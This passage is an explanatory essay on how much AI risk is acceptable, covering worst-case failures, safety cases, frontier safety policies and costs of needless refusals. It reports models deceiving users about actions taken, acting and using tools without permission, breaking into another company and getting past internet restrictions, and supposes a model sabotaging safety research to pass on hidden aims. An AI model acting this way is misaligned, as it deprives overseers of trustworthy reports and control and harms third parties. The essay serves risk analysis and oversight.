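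The developer would need a failure rate of one in 100 trillion to bring the second loss down to $100,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 300 trillion trials without a failure, equal to 300,000 years of the product's traffic.

Two risks with the same expected loss may not be equally acceptable. A certain loss of $100,000 a year has the same expected value as a one-in-100,000 chance each year of losing $10 billion. A company can budget for the first, but the second would bankrupt most companies and leave many of the people it hurt without compensation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi makes a similar distinction for accidents during AI training. He would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he considers unbounded damage a potentially very different situation.

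### When an attacker picks the failure

The formula uses an average loss, so it holds only if failures occur in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic. Suppose nearly all of a model's failures cost $100, but one in a billion costs $10 billion. At 1,000 failures a year, ordinary traffic would produce a $10 billion failure about once in a million years. These failures would add only $10,000 to the expected annual loss, bringing it to $110,000.

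Then an attacker finds a prompt that triggers the $10 billion failure half the time. Her first message has an expected loss of $5 billion. The company's tests were accurate, and the model's failure rate on everybody else's requests is still one in a million. But she decides how often to send that prompt, so its rarity in ordinary traffic no longer keeps the expected loss low. She can also increase the loss, for instance by attacking a hospital's computers on the night with the fewest staff on duty.

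A better estimate for this case would be the number of capable attackers, multiplied by the chance that each attacker finds a working prompt and by the loss that attacker would then cause. Testers can study the chance of finding a working prompt by attacking the model themselves. The number of attackers depends on what they stand to gain, so it may rise as models become more capable.

### Low stakes and continued retraining

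A developer can safely rely on averages in what Christiano calls a *low-stakes* situation, where people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Suppose a new vegetable becomes fashionable, and for a week a model that suggests recipes tells people to boil it when they should fry it. Some dinners are ruined, the company marks those answers as bad, and the next version does better. The company didn't have to foresee the vegetable, because it could train on the questions people asked. A change in the input distribution makes the model worse for a while, but the total damage before the next version is small. The company still has to judge the answers well, because retraining will make the model worse if raters reward recipes that sound impressive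 and taste bad.

Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from what has happened, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, should be at most about

ρk√T.

This total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks. If ρ is $100 and k is 10, and we ignore the constant factor that the formula leaves out, a million decisions may lose up to $1 million, or $1 each, while 100 million may lose up to $10 million, or 10 cents each. If ρ is instead $10 billion, the limit for a million decisions is $100 trillion, close to a year's world output, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for training problems with a simple, bowl-like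 shape. Training neural networks is not a problem of that shape, but Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect similar results.

The argument fails if one act can do lasting harm. If an agent wipes a hospital's only backup, retraining may stop the next version from doing the same, but it won't restore the records. Christiano's assumption also rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because the developer would then be unable to correct them. He imagines a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps over many days. Even there, things could get steadily worse if people couldn't understand the steps.

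The same model can be low-stakes in one product and high-stakes in another. Suppose a shop lets its assistant grant refunds of up to $100. One wrongful refund hardly matters. But if a customer posts a trick on a forum and 50,000 people use it overnight to get $100 each, the shop loses $5 million before staff can intervene. Capping total refunds at $10,000 a day makes the use low-stakes again, even though the model is just as easy to trick.

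The developer-intent sense of "aligned", measured by an average failure rate, is the relevant test when each failure does little harm and the developer will notice and correct failures before the harm adds up. The recipe model meets these conditions. When one failure could be ruinous, or nobody would notice failures in time, the relevant test is the worst-case sense, and it must cover anything an attacker could plausibly send. No current language model has met that standard for such a broad set of inputs, so the developer must limit what the model can do or who can use it, or not deploy it for that purpose.

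### Whether developers can learn from failures

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who blogs as agarriga, thinks developers can make many mistakes with alignment and still be fine. He compares them to engineers who learn from a fallen bridge. He expects no new model to suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, similarly told the publication Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

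*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example in which OpenAI gave some employees a model designed for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring it in limited form, the company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. OpenAI found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But it could learn this way because few people had access and it could withdraw the model. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so some of the harm from that failure fell on another company.

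Garriga-Alonso expects the process to work across generations because each aligned model can help people supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agrees that this is the main plan and has a reasonable chance of working. He worries most about a misaligned model sabotaging safety research. It might, for example, reverse the sign of a few experimental results so that its developers train a successor with the same hidden aims. The developers would see no failure to learn from, and the model would have corrupted the training process that Christiano's argument depends on.

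Hubinger also argues that the gap between successive models is growing, because capabilities improve exponentially. A researcher who had worked on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, replied that this depends on the unit. The length of the tasks that models can complete doubles at regular intervals, but the logarithm of that length rises in a straight line, as does the index. The gap may not be growing if it is measured by how often a new model would beat the previous one. Hubinger answered that the gap that matters is in how hard it is to oversee a system smarter than its overseer, which neither the index nor task length measures directly.

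Leike has a similar reservation about his own side's evidence. He told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. These researchers agree that developers have learned from failures so far. But nobody has tested whether people will still recognise a bad answer when the model understands the subject much better than they do, and retraining can only correct failures that a person or trusted system has noticed.

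### Russell's comparison with nuclear plants

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell supposes that people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year. He argues that the acceptable chance of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

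That conclusion also depends on how dangerous AI is now. The same interview gives two company heads' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe: 25 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai. Spread evenly over a century, 10 per cent is about 0.1 per cent a year, which is 100,000 to a million times Russell's limits. If the whole 10 per cent fell in a single year, the multiple would be 10 million to 100 million. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch quotes Russell as putting the gap at a factor of 10 million. The estimates are personal guesses, so all these multiples are rough. But even if 0.1 per cent a year is a thousand times too high, the risk is still at least a hundred times what Russell would accept.

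Russell's nuclear figure is stricter than the usual regulatory one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a benchmark of one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, which is a thousand times the rate Russell supposes. Its benchmark for a large early release of radiation is one per 100,000 years. If we apply the rest of Russell's reasoning to the core-damage figure, AI with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would be 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous.

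In another respect Russell is lenient, because he makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. A very bad meltdown might eventually kill several thousand people, whereas extinction would kill more than eight billion, so a limit based on expected deaths would be around a million times stricter than the one for meltdowns.

Society's tolerance of nuclear risk can also change. In May 2025 the White House ordered reforms to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that weaker nuclear regulation, pursued partly to supply AI with electricity, may lead society to tolerate more exposure to radiation. Russell wants governments to make such choices openly for AI. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asked them to set an acceptable level of risk for each type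 of consequence.

### Why engineering targets transfer poorly

Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for large aircraft, any catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers rely partly on calculation. For example, if an aircraft has three independent control systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

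This works because ice and metal wear aren't aimed at disabling all three systems. An attacker looks for a way to disable them all, and a prompt that defeats a model may also defeat the filter around it. Airliners and reactors face attackers too, but locked cockpit doors and armed guards deal with them, and the targets for accidental failure don't cover hijacking or sabotage. An AI developer that adopted one of these targets would still need a separate standard for attacks.

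Setting an acceptable level of risk would also require choosing a unit. Nuclear power has the reactor-year and aviation has the flight hour, but AI has no equally natural unit, because a model might cause a disaster through one answer or through a month of work by thousands of agents. If an annual risk of one in ten million were spread evenly over a billion independent responses, each response could carry a risk of only one in ten million billion.

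Engineers also know a good deal about how a new aircraft will differ from the last one. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its safety arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Experience with one AI model is therefore weaker evidence about the next than experience with one aircraft is.

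### What regulators and companies ask for

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to writing their own criteria for accepting "systemic" risks, deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, and using that decision when choosing whether to develop or sell the model.

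The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more demanding about methods. Appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A small model that can't describe a simple chemical reaction might qualify for this exception, but a leading model that scores well in chemistry wouldn't. Conclusively ruling out a risk resembles the worst-case sense of alignment, but the Code requires it only as a condition for using a less advanced method. The main decision concerns the risk that remains after all safeguards inside and outside the model.

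Companies have also written their own frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that these are meant to keep the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

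OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules, describes how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Severe harm includes an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, adds a safety margin, and documents why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. Its rules for accepting risk don't set a maximum probability. A company that would tolerate an expected loss of $100,000 a year from such incidents would have to keep the annual chance of a $1 billion incident to no more than one in 10,000, but a company with a higher tolerance could release a much riskier model under the same framework.

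OpenAI's capability tests come close to worst-case reasoning. They estimate what a model could do or help somebody do, however rarely ordinary users ask for it. The company treats one round of results as a lower limit on the model's abilities, since users may find better ways to bring them out. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may act as though the model has. But it can still release a dangerous model if it judges the safeguards sufficient, many of which are outside the model.

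### Two release decisions

OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra after becoming worried about the model's cyber capabilities before release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It placed the model under its strictest controls and paused many internal jobs until their computing environments met a higher standard. In September, the company said that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

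OpenAI restricted access to Astra, which is mainly a safeguard outside the model. The restriction reduces the number of possible attackers and lets the company choose users it has reason to trust. OpenAI didn't claim that Astra would never carry out a harmful attack. The worst-case failure rate still matters for the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests, because a jailbreak could give an ordinary customer some of what OpenAI meant to reserve for the testers.

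OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of how it behaved when no one was attacking it. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always truthful with users about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Both are failures to follow developer intent, and OpenAI found them by comparing the model with its predecessor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal one about a model that wouldn't have been good for users.

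OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of a modest change in average behaviour, but only restricted GPT-6 Astra, which had a capability that could do enormous harm. The company had different remedies available for the two problems. It can withhold a cyber tool from most customers and still sell them the rest of the product, but it can't easily separate out a tendency to misreport completed work, because that affects nearly every task. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions.

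### Safety cases

A *safety case* is an organised argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries and say that a safety case's makers must be able to defend it. A test report might record that a model passed 3,000 trials. A safety case would also have to explain why those trials are good evidence about the intended use, and what would limit the damage if they were misleading.

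On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases a goal. Under its guidelines, developers should measure alignment, run worst-case stress tests, and check whether the model has noticed that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also describes safeguards outside the model, including records of agents' actions that nobody can alter and an alarm that alerts a person and automatically pauses a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a good safety case under them wouldn't by itself justify releasing the model.

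thezvi thinks full implementation would be a great improvement but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. His second point matters for telling the two kinds of safety apart. If a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, blocks every escape attempt, the number of escapes is zero. Only the number of attempts tells the developer whether the model follows its intent.

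*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains which protections the company relies on at each stage. During training, OpenAI can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, and keeps frontier training off the live internet. Once employees and then customers use a model for real work, the model needs wider access, so alignment and controls on the whole system matter more. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI built a control that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds. Stopping a job quickly lowers the stakes in some situations by shortening the delay in Christiano's formula, though an agent can still do a lot in 35 seconds.

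thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month pilot in which six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer, whether strong tests and red-teaming can bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Red-teaming searches for bad cases, while the record of internal use provides evidence about typical behaviour. Monitoring is a safeguard that can work even if the model is misaligned. thezvi welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

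No single kind of test can replace the others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes methods that include fixed tests for known problems, monitoring of models in training and use, and AI agents that search for violations. The main limit of agent searches, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), is that their results depend on the agents' skill and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real work. Fixed tests cover only risks that somebody has already thought of.

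According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. They leave open who would enforce the limits.

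### The cost of caution

The calculation should also include the losses from needless refusals. Anthropic's first filters refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, and its later ones refused 0.05 per cent. On a billion requests a year, those rates would mean 3.8 million and 500,000 refusals. Some would be justified, but dangerous requests are rare, so many would probably affect people with a legitimate purpose.

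If all 500,000 are needless and each wastes $1 of somebody's time, the filter costs $500,000 a year. It pays for itself if it removes even a one-in-20,000 annual chance of a $10 billion nerve agent disaster. But if it only prevents the 1,000 wrong expense totals, it costs five times the $100,000 it saves.

An average can hide the worst refusals just as it hides the worst answers. Most people who get a needless refusal will rephrase the request or look elsewhere. A nurse who urgently needs to know how much of a drug is fatal may not have time to do either. A security engineer might need help finding the vulnerability someone is using to attack a hospital, and her request could look much like the attacker's. Restricting a capability to approved users helps the engineer only if she already has approval when the attack begins.

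Safety measures also delay research and require more computing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it checked the models' behaviour and its safeguards. In September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays to research, and that its monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that people can't proceed with their work until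 it meets the new requirements.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a new model would bring its users $10 million of benefits a day. A two-week delay costs them up to $140 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss by more than 1.4 percentage points. The delay costs less if it only postpones the benefits, but some losses are permanent. If the model would have helped doctors find a treatment two weeks sooner, some patients may die waiting for it.

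If customers respond to a delay by moving to a less careful company, the cautious company loses business without making the world much safer. InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let developers take precautions without falling behind. It has a commercial interest in binding its rivals to the same rules, but the argument also applies to any other company considering a delay.
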